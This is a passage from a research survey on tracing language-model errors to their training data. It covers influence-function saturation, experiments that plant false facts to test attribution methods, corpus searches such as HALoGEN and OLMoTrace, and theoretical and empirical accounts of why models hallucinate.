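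The loss causes part of the problem. Its gradient for each word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If the model has learned a statement well enough to predict the key word with 99% probability, the gradient shrinks to a hundredth of its maximum size. Akyürek and colleagues had already identified a version of this problem, which they called saturation. When the gradients for the few words that matter are this small, those for the hundreds of other words in the document outweigh them. Yu and colleagues used a different loss, the negative log-odds, which removes the factor of 1 − p, and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. Together the two changes raised recall by 35 percentage points for TrackStar and by 72 for a plain dot product.

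They also tested the new loss on the real facts in Akyürek's benchmark by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model. When they removed the most documents, the new loss increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. The revised scores were therefore better at finding documents that the model's correct answers depended on.

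Nobody appears to have repeated this with wrong answers, where saturation could be especially misleading. If a model was trained on thousands of pages that repeat a popular myth, it will predict the myth's key words confidently, and each of those pages will have a small gradient. An influence method could then rank loosely related passages above the pages that taught the model the error, which would lead researchers to think the model was guessing when it was repeating its sources.

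Some developers now claim only that their tools approximate influence. The system in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training passages whose internal representations are most similar to an output, because calculating the inverse Hessian isn't feasible at that scale. The paper calls the result "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

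## Planting false facts and tracing them to their documents

Influence estimates for natural errors are hard to check because nobody knows which documents the errors came from. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding false statements to the training data. If a model repeats a planted statement, and a second model trained on the same data without that statement does not, then the wrong answer has a known source.

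### Swapped names in news summaries

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, traced planted errors in a model that summarised news articles. They took training pairs in which the article and its summary both mentioned England, and changed "England" to "China" in about half of the summaries. In one altered summary, China reached the quarter-finals of the Women's World Cup, although the article was about England. They also changed Wales to Scotland, Australia to France and London to Belfast. Each swap affected between 0.35% and 1.2% of the training data, and the trained model made the same swaps when it summarised new articles.

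An example about any football team might make both the wrong summary and the correct one more probable, so Ladhak's team looked for examples that favoured the wrong summary over the correct one:

1. Take five summaries with the same error and write a corrected version of each, changing only the wrong name.
2. Make two copies of the model. Train one for a few steps on the corrected summaries and the other for a few steps on the wrong ones.
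3. Score each training example by its loss under the corrected copy minus its loss under the other copy.
4. Train a classifier to distinguish the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, and use it to rank the whole training set.

An altered summary gets a high score because it becomes harder to predict as the model learns to write "England" and easier to predict as the model learns to write "China".

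The team measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over a method's ranking, down to the last altered example. Averaged over the four swaps, their method scored 93.2%, compared with 12.9% for keyword search, 3.2% for TracIn and 0.8% for a random order. Most of the gain came from the contrast between wrong and corrected summaries. On the London and Belfast swap, the score fell from 96.4% to 86.5% without the classifier, and to 17.7% without the contrast as well. Adding both to TracIn raised its score from 2.1% to 86.8%.

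The same contrast might help with the 1,592 wrong answers that Chang and colleagues traced, but it requires someone to supply the correct answer. The published version also starts from several examples of the same error and finds the training examples behind that type of error, rather than those behind an individual answer.

Ladhak and colleagues also tried the method on real errors, whose sources they did not know, and checked the results by retraining. A model trained on *New York Times* summaries named a person missing from the article in 18.1% of its own summaries. The rate fell to 11.9% after they removed the 20,000 highest-ranked examples and to 5.2% after they removed 50,000. Removing 50,000 examples chosen by keyword search reduced it only to 14.8%. In a second test, on restaurant descriptions, the error rate fell from 6.1% to 2.8%. Many of these errors evidently depended on faulty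 examples. The team warn that others may come from misleading patterns the model has learned, which removing examples might not fix.

### False answers that no document states

The factual-attribution task in *DATE-LM* tests short factual answers by swapping names in the training data. The researchers chose 20 swaps, such as Google for Microsoft, and set aside 10% of the questions about each original name for testing. They changed half of the remaining answers to the wrong name. One altered example gives Canada instead of Italy as the country where the cheese caciocavallo was created. Adding 3,000 unrelated facts brought the training set to 5,473 examples.

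They trained three models on this set and checked whether it had caused the false answers by comparing each with a version that had not learned the planted facts. The last column below is the remainder after the two published figures:

| Model | Learned the planted facts? | Planted false answer | Right answer | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | No | 2.3% | 24.2% | 73.5% |
| Pythia 1B | Yes | 9.1% | 29.3% | 61.6% |
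| Llama 3.2 1B | No | 0.8% | 51.2% | 48.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | 13.6% | 57.0% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 1.9% | 85.5% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 43.6% | 37.2% | 19.2% |

The two small models learned some true facts along with the false ones. Llama 3.1 8B already knew most of the true facts, so it gained nothing from them, and its accuracy fell by more than half.

The comparison also gives a rough estimate of the share of false answers that would have occurred without the planted examples, which is about 4% for Llama 3.1 8B (1.9 ÷ 43.6) and about 25% for Pythia. Attributing such an answer to the planted examples would be wrong, but the benchmark would count it as correct. The benchmark may avoid some of these cases because it scores only questions on which a model gave the planted answer in all five attempts.

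None of the altered training examples states the wrong answer that a method has to trace. When asked where Pietro Ferrero died, a model answered Canada instead of Italy. The question was not in the training set, so the model must have generalized the swap from other examples, like the one about cheese. The answer depends on those examples as a group, but none of them supports it, so an entailment check would reject them all.

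The table shows how many of the altered examples each method placed in its top fifty. The last column shows how often Llama 3.1 8B still gave the planted answers after the researchers removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each name and retrained the model.

| Method | Recall@50, Pythia 1B | Recall@50, Llama 3.2 1B | Recall@50, Llama 3.1 8B | False answers after removal, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
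| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 | 27.3% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 | 20.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 | 32.5% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 | 1.0% |
| LESS (a gradient method for selecting training data) | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 | 23.0% |
| DataInf (an influence approximation) | 0.472 | 0.475 | not run | not run |
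| EK-FAC (an influence approximation) | 0.465 | 0.485 | not run | not run |

The training set contains an average of about 62 altered examples per swap, so a list of fifty can hold only about 80% of them. The best scores are therefore closer to the achievable maximum than they appear.

For the largest model in *DATE-LM*, comparing internal representations did as well as the best gradient method, and the gradient dot product did worse than keyword search. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that attribution methods consistently outperform the simpler searches.

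Gradient cosine and representation similarity had almost the same recall on Llama 3.1 8B, but their results differed in the removal test. The planted answers nearly disappeared when the removed examples were chosen using gradient cosine, and survived a fifth of the time when they were chosen using representation similarity. Gradient cosine may have been much better at finding the examples that mattered most. However, the published comparison doesn't include a model retrained after removing ten random examples. The test used only questions on which the original model always gave the planted answer, so the rate of planted answers would probably have fallen in any retrained model. It is also surprising that removing about ten of 62 examples would almost eliminate the false answers.

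The benchmark leaves out wrong answers that don't match the planted one. These made up 19.2% of all answers for Llama 3.1 8B and 61.6% for Pythia. Some were presumably guesses, and an attribution method should name no source for those. Others may still have depended on the planted examples.

### Errors beyond the planted answer

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found that planted falsehoods do cause errors of other kinds. They did not test any attribution methods, but their twin models are the most carefully matched of those in these studies. They trained one model on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". A twin saw the same text in the same order, but with the true capitals. A second truthful twin used a different random seed, to show how often two truthful models disagree by chance. For any type of change, such as from a right answer to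 a wrong one:

excess change = rate of change from the twin to the planted model − rate of change between the two twins

In one experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group of cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. With Gemma 2 9B, planting false capitals reduced correct picks by 26.4 points, from 88.1% to 61.7%, but increased picks of the planted city by only 10.3 points. Most of the extra errors named a third city. These wrong answers seem to have depended on the planted statements, even though no planted statement contained them.

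Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales, but police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After training on the posts, 15 of 36 model answers stated that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183. Others gave 133, 13 or 18, so a search for the planted number would miss more than half of the false answers.

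Parts of one false sentence can have different origins. When asked how many people were charged, models trained on neutral text instead of the posts often answered 133. A sentence about 133 arson arrests could therefore combine a claim from the posts with a number that has no planted source.

A further experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" that gave the true figure of 24 produced claims of arrests in 58.3% of responses. Passages that gave the false figure of 183 but correctly described charges produced that figure in 41.7% of responses and no claims of arrests. A single attribution for the whole sentence would hide this difference, so each claim needs its own attribution.

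### Tracing answers to invented articles

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested source tracing on whole documents. They used a language model to write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about things that do not exist, filtered out topics that seemed to be real, and wrote five short questions about each article. They then traced the answers of nine models trained further on this collection, FakeWiki. An answer counts as right if it agrees with the invented article, so the planted facts are not planted errors.

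The task is to rank candidate documents by how well they support a model's response. The correct choices include the original article, a paraphrase and an article on an unrelated subject with the same facts embedded in it. The candidates also include "anti-documents", copies of the articles with just enough text changed or deleted that they no longer answer any of the five questions correctly. For example, an anti-document about an invented town might describe the same streets and festivals but omit the founding date. A method that matches only the topic could easily rank it as highly as the original.

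The team put each question to the models in five ways. Their best method, ScoringModel, is a small neural network that learns from responses with known sources to match responses to documents. They tested it on articles held back from its training and compared it with the best of eleven search methods, chosen separately for each model and type of question:

| How the team asked the question | Best search method, Recall@10 | ScoringModel, Recall@10 |
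|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| With many key words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| In a role-play frame | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| After irrelevant sentences | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirectly, for instance as a riddle | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

The abstract's figure of 35.0% for the best search method comes from a comparison with seven methods instead of eleven. ScoringModel did better in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question type.

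The results are not split by whether the model's answer was right. Wrong answers were probably included, because the article behind each question determines which documents count as correct, whatever the model answered. If so, some of the successes are hard to interpret, because the benchmark would count the original article as correct whether the model had garbled it or guessed. An anti-document with a changed date might state the model's wrong answer, and choosing it would still count as a mistake.

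Much of the information about the source may also come from the question. For plain questions to Llama 3.1 8B, one search method found a correct document 33.3% of the time using the question and the answer, but only 4.3% using the answer alone. This is not surprising, because the expected answers were at most five words long, but it means that a method could find the right article without using anything distinctive in a wrong answer. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier caution that a high rank is evidence of support among the candidates, not proof that the document caused the response.

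### A proposal for a complete test

Combining these designs could produce a test that covers right and wrong answers, each with and without a source. The following is a proposal, not a published experiment.

Researchers would invent several hundred people and write one document about each. A true document names the employer recorded as correct in the test, a false document names a different employer, and an anti-document describes the person without naming an employer. They would then randomly split the people into two halves and train one model on the documents about each half, replacing the other half's documents with neutral text of the same length. Each model would serve as the other's twin, which avoids training a separate twin for every person. They would repeat the training with several random seeds to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

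For each answer, the researchers would calculate:

dependence = rate of the answer with the document − rate of the answer without it

If models give an answer 80% of the time with the document and 5% of the time without it, the answer has a source. If both rates are about 30%, it has none. It would be best not to score an answer whose rates fall in between, such as 60% and 30%, because the document accounts for only some of its occurrences.

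Lora Johnston, the invented employee of Microsoft Teams from the constructed example, can illustrate every case:

| Document about Lora Johnston | Model's answer | Twin's answer | Type of case | Faithful attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Microsoft Teams | Usually something else | Right, with a source | The true document |
| True | Microsoft Teams | Microsoft Teams, just as often | Right, no source | None |
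| False | Campari Group | Usually something else | Wrong, with a source | The false document |
| True, but also mentions Kyle Goodwin's job at Campari Group | Campari Group | Usually something else | Wrong, with a source | The true document |
| Anti-document | Campari Group | Campari Group, just as often | Wrong, no source | None |

"No source" here means no planted source.

Each type of case needs its own scores. For cases with a source, the researchers would report precision and the omission rate, the share of true sources that a method fails to name. For cases without one, they would report the false-attribution rate. Suppose each row of the table occurs 100 times and the researchers score two simple methods. One always names the document about the person in the question, and the other names a document only if that document states the model's answer about that person.

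| Type of case | Score | Names the person's document | Names a document stating the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with a source | Precision | 100% | 100% |
| Right, with a source | Omission | 0% | 0% |
| Right, no source | False attribution | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong, with a source | Precision | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong, with a source | Omission | 0% | 50% |
| Wrong, no source | False attribution | 100% | 0% |

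A test that used only right answers with known sources would give both methods a perfect score, even though neither measures whether an answer depends on a document. The methods differ only on wrong answers, where one attributes every guess to a document and the other misses every document whose contents the model garbled.

Methods that rank documents also need a way to return "no source". *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* addresses the related problem of deciding which documents were in a model's training data, and uses documents known to be unseen to limit the rate of false identifications. In the proposed test, answers about people whose documents the model never saw could serve the same purpose. The researchers would set aside 200 of these answers, record the highest score a method gives any document for each answer, and choose a cutoff that only ten of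 the 200 scores exceed. The method would then credit a document for about 5% of similar guesses, and the researchers could compare methods by how many true sources each one misses at that rate.

### How planted facts differ from natural errors

Planted facts usually appear repeatedly and late in training, which makes them easier for a model to learn. Each swap used hundreds or thousands of altered summaries, and the bushfire posts supplied 100 passages in a short run of extra training. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) describes planting invented facts to mark a dataset. Models memorised these facts better when the passages were longer, made up more of the training data and covered more varied details. A false claim that appears on one obscure web page, early in a long training run, probably affects the model much less.

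Later training can also remove the planted answer without removing its effects. As training on the bushfire data continued, replies giving 183 as the number of people charged fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48. But the models' answers remained far too high. Tian and Rizoiu checked each reply against thresholds of 50 and 100, both well above the true figure of 24, and wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Models trained on neutral text also got 68 of 96 wrong, so the posts explain only some of these errors. A test that scored only exact matches would still miss whatever effect remained.

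Repeating a fact makes it easier to learn, but Yu and colleagues found that it also makes the fact's sources harder for influence methods to find. In that respect, a planted test may be harder than tracing a natural error with one source. Keyword search did well in their experiments because each invented fact had distinctive words, but it did badly in *DATE-LM*, where no document stated the answer. Yu and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks lead to conflicting conclusions because they differ in several ways at once. A method's rank in one planted test is therefore weak evidence of how well it would trace natural errors.

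Natural errors may also depend on a large group of pages instead of a single source. The proposed test would count such an answer as having no source unless the researchers planted the whole group. They could write many documents about other people named Johnston who work at Campari Group, without mentioning Lora, and then train a twin without any of these documents. A faithful method would credit the group for the model's answer about Lora.

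## Searching training corpora for the origin of wrong answers

Nobody knows in advance where a natural error came from, but researchers can search the training corpus for the false statement, or for the fact that should have prevented it. A search requires access to the corpus, which most developers keep private, but no retraining or gradients. Searches often find the words of a wrong answer in the training data, but a match is weak evidence that the answer depended on that text. Some errors have no source in the corpus.

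### HALoGEN's classes in practice

The researchers behind *HALoGEN* applied its three types of error to three tasks. Type A still means that the corpus contains the correct fact, Type B a false or out-of-context one, and Type C neither, but the working definitions differ from task to task:

| False statement | Type A | Type B | Type C | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software package that does not exist | Not used | The package's name occurs in the corpus | Not used | 38–72% of the names were Type B |
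| A university that a US senator did not attend | A Wikipedia article in the corpus gives the right university | The senator's name occurs with the wrong university, and a sample of ten documents supports the link | The name occurs with neither university | Type A was common |
| A meeting between two people whose lives did not overlap | The corpus gives both people's dates of birth and death | One document contains both names | The corpus lacks the dates for at least one of them | Type B was rare |

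In the meeting task, an error counts as Type B if a document mentions both people, even in unrelated paragraphs, whereas in the senator task a document has to state the false claim. The share of errors of each type therefore measures something different in each task.

### Invented software packages

The models wrote Python programs for 1,085 problems from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A checking program extracted every package that the code imported and looked it up in the Python Package Index, the main public catalogue, and then in Python's own documentation. It counted a name as invented if neither listed it. The researchers then searched a corpus for each different invented name:

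| Model | Corpus searched | Names found | Names not found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma | 28 | 45 | 38% |
| Llama-2 7B | C4 | 23 | 30 | 43% |
| Llama-2 13B | C4 | 26 | 32 | 45% |
| Llama-2 70B | C4 | 31 | 30 | 51% |
| Llama-3 8B | C4 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Llama-3 70B | C4 | 21 | 8 | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 | 22 | 42% |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 | 12 | 52% |

The share is higher for the stronger Llama models, mainly because they invented fewer names that are not in C4. Llama-2 7B invented 30 such names and Llama-3 70B invented 8, while the numbers that were in C4 were similar (23 and 21). Llama-3 70B's share of 72% is based on only 29 names, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 85%. The share also counts each name once, however often the model used it, and Llama-3 70B's 29 names account for 100 invented imports.

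Some matches mean very little, because the invented names include "container", "my_class" and "your_module", and a word like "container" will turn up in any large collection of text. The study did not include a control search for plausible package names that no model had produced, so we can't tell whether 38% or 72% is high.

The researchers also read some of the matching documents for five invented packages per model. In some, a programmer had imported a file from the same project, which works there but not elsewhere. In others, the name belonged to a discontinued package, a function inside another package, or a program in a different language. These documents are correct in context. If the errors came from them, the model took a true statement out of context, and a search for documents that state the falsehood would have missed the source.

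Some of the answers counted as wrong were correct. The researchers found that certain packages have a different name in the index. For example, programmers correctly import Django REST framework as rest_framework, but that name was counted as invented because the index lists the package as djangorestframework. Part of the apparent evidence for bad sources therefore comes from flaws in the answer key, as it does for many of the 1,592 wrong answers that Chang and colleagues traced.

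### Senators and facts the model already had

In the senator questions, the researchers asked whether any senator had ever represented a given state and attended a given university, and the right answer was always no. A model that answered yes had to name someone, and it usually gave the wrong university for that person. The researchers analysed 500 instances for five Llama models and OLMo, and found that C4 commonly contained the correct university for the senators whose universities the Llama models got wrong.

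This makes missing data an unlikely explanation for many of these errors, but it doesn't show where they came from. The model could have garbled the correct article, guessed a university that many senators attended, or followed the suggestion in the question. A faithful attribution would name the article only if the model had garbled it.

The definitions also favour Type A, because it requires only one correct Wikipedia article anywhere in the corpus, while Type B depends on a sample of ten documents. If 1% of the documents that mention both the senator and the wrong university stated the falsehood, a sample of ten would include such a document only about 10% of the time.

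Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give more direct evidence that models get facts wrong even when they can recall them. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists except for one detail, which fitted only one of them, and asked models from four families which scientist was described. They also asked about that detail separately, in one question for each scientist. The models answered both separate questions wrongly in at most 5.5% of errors. In 36% to 80% of errors, depending on the model and its settings, they answered both correctly, so the fact was retrievable from the weights. *HALoGEN*'s search cannot show this.

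Hu and colleagues argue that a common association from training overrides the detail that determines the correct answer. In their example, a model reads about a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and still answers Einstein. If they are right, the wrong answer depends on the many documents that link Einstein with relativity, and the document containing the overlooked fact is not its source. But they did not measure how often either association occurs in training data. Their own check also counts against the simplest version of the idea, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two.

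### Meetings that never happened

For the third task, the researchers asked models to describe "the famous meeting" between two people who could not have met. OLMo described 1,256 such meetings in response to 1,500 prompts, Llama-2 13B described 410 and Llama-3 8B described 115. In samples of 100 from each model, the two names rarely occurred in the same document.

This is stronger evidence than the package results. For most of the invented meetings, the search found no document containing both names, and even finding one would have been only weak evidence of a source. The models almost certainly did not copy these meetings from documents that described them.

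Details in a wrong answer may still have come from the training data. Falcon 40B, for example, answered that the comedian Joan Rivers and Irene Stefani had worked together as writers on *The Tonight Show*. Pages about Rivers's television career could well have contributed to that answer without mentioning Stefani. *HALoGEN* would not count those pages as evidence of a Type B error, although the answer might have been different without them.

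Two smaller checks also show the gap between finding words and finding facts. When models introduced new terms while simplifying a text, 65.3% of the terms the researchers could check occurred in the pretraining data (the general text a model learns from first). When OLMo added outside facts to a summary, the researchers sampled ten relevant documents for each fact they could trace and found no support for any of the facts.

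### Stand-in corpora and missing causes

OLMo was the only model whose training data the researchers could search. For the Llama models, they searched C4 instead, which was part of the first Llama's training data, but Meta has not confirmed using it for the later ones. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they searched OpenWebText, a public imitation of the training data for the much older GPT-2.

A match in a stand-in corpus is some evidence that the text was also in the model's real training data, because text in one large web collection often occurs in others. Failing to find a match is much weaker evidence that the text was absent. OpenAI's training data probably includes far more program code than OpenWebText, so it may have contained many of the 12 GPT-4 package names that were "not found". Type C is therefore the least certain class for any model with private training data.

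Even a complete corpus wouldn't show what caused an error. *HALoGEN* acknowledges this and leaves to future work whether a model would still make an error if a particular document were removed from its training data. It also notes that a corpus may imply a fact without stating it, which a search for names would miss. The study can narrow the possible explanations by showing that a model had the chance to learn the right fact, or had no description of a meeting to copy, but it cannot choose between the explanations that remain.

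### How OLMoTrace finds a match

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the complete training data of its OLMo models, so its OLMoTrace tool can search all of it, including the post-training data, and needs no stand-in. Liu and colleagues describe five steps:

1. From each position in the response, find the longest stretch that occurs word for word in the training data. Stretches cannot begin or end in the middle of a word or continue past the end of a sentence, and the tool drops any that lie inside a longer match.
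2. Keep the most distinctive stretches. The tool multiplies together the frequencies of a stretch's tokens in the training data and keeps the stretches with the lowest results, which are usually long or contain rare words. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the response, or 23 for an average response of 458 tokens.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
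4. Merge overlapping stretches into one highlight, and combine extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by keyword similarity to the question and response together.

The first step is fast because it uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Identical phrases are therefore next to each other in the index, so a single lookup finds the longest match from a given position.

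Merging overlapping matches can make a false sentence look copied. In the constructed example, bro-goo-aus-joh contains "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams" and "Kyle Goodwin works at Campari Group". If a longer response included the false sentence "Lora Johnston works at Campari Group", the tool could match "Lora Johnston works at" and "works at Campari Group". If the second step kept both matches, the tool would merge them and highlight the whole false sentence, although no document contains it. A user who opened the document would see the mistake and might see how the model could have made it.

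Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o score the relevance of the retrieved documents for 98 conversations. The first document averaged 1.82 out of 3, and the first five averaged 1.50. These scores measure whether a document is on the right topic, not whether it supports the answer or contributed to it.

### What a match shows

The clearest case of a wrong answer traced with OLMoTrace is a model's false claim about its knowledge cutoff. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) reports that Ai2's 13-billion-parameter model gave the date as August 2023, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found August 2023 in post-training examples, and Ai2 then removed text containing such dates from the data for its 32-billion-parameter model.

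The examples are a very plausible source. The date is specific, the subject is narrow, and the examples taught the model how to answer questions like this one. They may have accurately described some other model, which would make this an out-of-context error. But Liu does not report whether the larger model stopped giving the date. Even if it did, the difference in size could be the reason, so a fair test would require retraining the 13-billion-weight model without the examples.

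Hannaneh Hajishirzi, a senior research director at Ai2 who helped build the tool, told the technology news site GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause", but added that the connection makes sense intuitively. Jiacheng Liu, the project's lead researcher, said that some false claims do trace back to documents that are wrong. His team's paper warns against reading matches as causes or evidence, but the team chose word overlap because it assumed that overlapping examples are likely to be influential.

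That assumption is reasonable for a long, unusual phrase but much weaker for a short fact that many pages state. Chang and colleagues found that the passages with the most effect on an answer were often not the ones that stated it. Arithmetic is another reason for caution. Ai2's researchers found the sum 36 + 59 = 95 several times in their training data and suggested that a model could be repeating it. Anthropic had traced the same answer to a calculation inside its own model. A model that can add would give 95 even if it had never seen the sum, so the match doesn't show whether the model repeated the answer or calculated it.

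A search can also miss a source that is in the corpus. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. The tool did well on fragments of seven tokens, but for fragments longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than a rival method's. Each changed name splits a match into shorter pieces, which occur in many documents, so the true source no longer ranks first. A wrong answer that paraphrases its source would presumably cause the same problem.

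The approach is still useful for exploring a model's data despite these limits. Ai2 again released the full training data with its Olmo 3 models in November 2025, and says users can trace the models' intermediate reasoning as well as their answers.

### Errors from error-free data

Corpus searches look for a document behind each error, but a model can make errors even if every document in the corpus is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

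A birthday is an arbitrary fact, because nothing else about a person reveals it. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 true statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. Alan Turing devised a rule that uses the share of items seen exactly once, here 20%, to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. So about 20% of further questions about birthdays would be about people whose birthday is missing from the corpus. If the model answers those questions with a date, it has to guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

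The people who appear once are mostly a way of estimating how many are missing. A model could in principle memorise every birthday it saw once and still get the missing ones wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2 ÷ W − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration and is small if the model gives high probabilities to about the same share of its own outputs as of the training text. If 20% of facts are seen once and δ = 0, the error rate is at least about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. The familiar version of the result, that the error rate is at least the share of facts seen once, is therefore accurate only for very large datasets.

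The theorem is a special case of a broader argument that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. Any language model can be used to classify statements as true or false by accepting those it gives a high enough probability. If the data contains no pattern that separates true birthdays from false ones, this classifier will often be wrong, and the model will produce errors at roughly twice the classifier's error rate or more.

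The result applies to calibrated base models and does not make errors inevitable, since a model that always says "I don't know" makes none. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after later training because tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

They also accept that models repeat errors in their training data, so the theorem doesn't show what share of real errors are guesses. It does show that some errors have no source document to find. A search for "3 July" would return thousands of pages, including other people's birthdays, but attributing DeepSeek's answer to any one of them would almost certainly be wrong.

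Simulations broadly agree with the theory. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested very simple models that predict text from short word sequences. The share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts that appeared once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved the false statements in some cases. The falsehoods therefore depended on how often the training data repeated true statements, which no citation of a single document could express.

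Frequency matters in real corpora too. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) examines how often the words in models' answers occur in the pretraining data. When models could not copy the answer from a supplied text, they gave fewer false answers on average to prompts made up of more common phrases. A more modest use of corpus searches is therefore to flag answers that are likely to be wrong.

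But the lack of a matching document doesn't prove that an answer is false. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that scientific facts, unlike birthdays, have structure that makes some unseen statements more plausible than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and checked the proposals against results published after the models' training data ended. Models trained on data in which more facts appeared only once made more correct proposals, though no training document states them. A model that produces such true statements will also produce false ones, and if each candidate has an even chance of being true, it should make about one discovery for every false statement.

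### Falsehoods learned from the model's own reasoning

A model can also learn a false statement from text it wrote itself. Many developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a question several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. An attempt usually includes a long passage of reasoning, but the reward depends only on the final answer. If the reasoning contains a false statement and the answer is right, training makes the model more likely to produce both.

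Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models learn such statements. In their illustration, a model correctly answers "Mount Everest" after suggesting along the way that the mountain is in Arizona. They trained six open models on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets, one about articles and short books and the other general trivia. GPT-4.1-mini then picked out false statements from the reasoning in rewarded attempts. It turned each into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood as the "correct" option and three other wrong answers as alternatives. For each falsehood:

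memorization score = average recall at later stages of training − recall just before the model was rewarded for it

Recall rose by 4.83 percentage points on average. For falsehoods that the same models produced on questions they never trained on, it rose by only 0.17 points. The effect appeared in all six models and on both datasets, averaging 5.66 points for the articles and books and 4.01 for the trivia.

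Retracting a false statement hardly helped. On the trivia questions, the scores for retracted and unretracted falsehoods differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. This makes sense because the reward raises the probability of every part of a successful attempt, including the part that the model later corrects. The effect was stronger on harder questions, probably because the method gives each successful attempt more weight when few succeed.

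The increase of 4.83 points measures how often models chose a falsehood from a list, which, as Atmakuru and Goyal note, is different from stating it unprompted. It therefore doesn't measure how many more wrong answers users would see. Two further checks make it unlikely that the multiple-choice format produced the whole effect. After the reward, the probability of the model writing the falsehood in response to the original question also rose sharply, with no comparable rise for the untrained questions. Models also chose "None of the above", when it replaced one of the alternatives, 7.23 points less often after the reward than before.

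The two groups of falsehoods come from different questions, so some of the increase could be due to training on a question, whatever the model wrote about it. A stricter control would use falsehoods from failed attempts at the same questions.

If a model later repeats one of these falsehoods because training rewarded it, searching the pretraining corpus won't reveal the cause. OLMoTrace's index includes the published dataset for reinforcement learning, but that dataset can't contain what a model wrote while training on it. The search might still find a page that happens to state the same falsehood, and that page would look like the source.

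The falsehood may still have begun in the corpus. The model must have had some tendency to write it before it was first rewarded for doing so, and that tendency could have come from a false document, a garbled one or a guess. An answer might then depend on both a document and a rewarded attempt. To trace it, developers would have to save the attempts they reward, which ordinary releases of training data leave out, and search them along with the corpus.

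## Testing whether a model used the source it credits

Retraining a model without one document takes so much compute that several research teams instead supply the source with the question, for example as a retrieved passage or a user's suggestion, so they can easily remove or change it. These experiments test how a model credits sources in its prompt, so a model could do well on them and still be unable to recall which training document a fact came from. A poor result is more informative, because a source in the prompt should be much easier to identify than one among millions of training documents.

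### Citing a document after the answer is settled

Wallat and colleagues suspected that models often generate an answer first and then cite whichever passage contains the same words. They tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter Cohere model trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model answered questions using five Wikipedia passages and attached citations to particular phrases in its answers. The researchers copied one of those phrases, usually only two to four tokens long, to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. Because a phrase such as "Emperor penguin" isn't evidence for an answer by itself, they took a citation of the altered passage as a sign of word matching.

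The phrase reappeared in 63–70% of the new answers. In those answers, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if it was a random document, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

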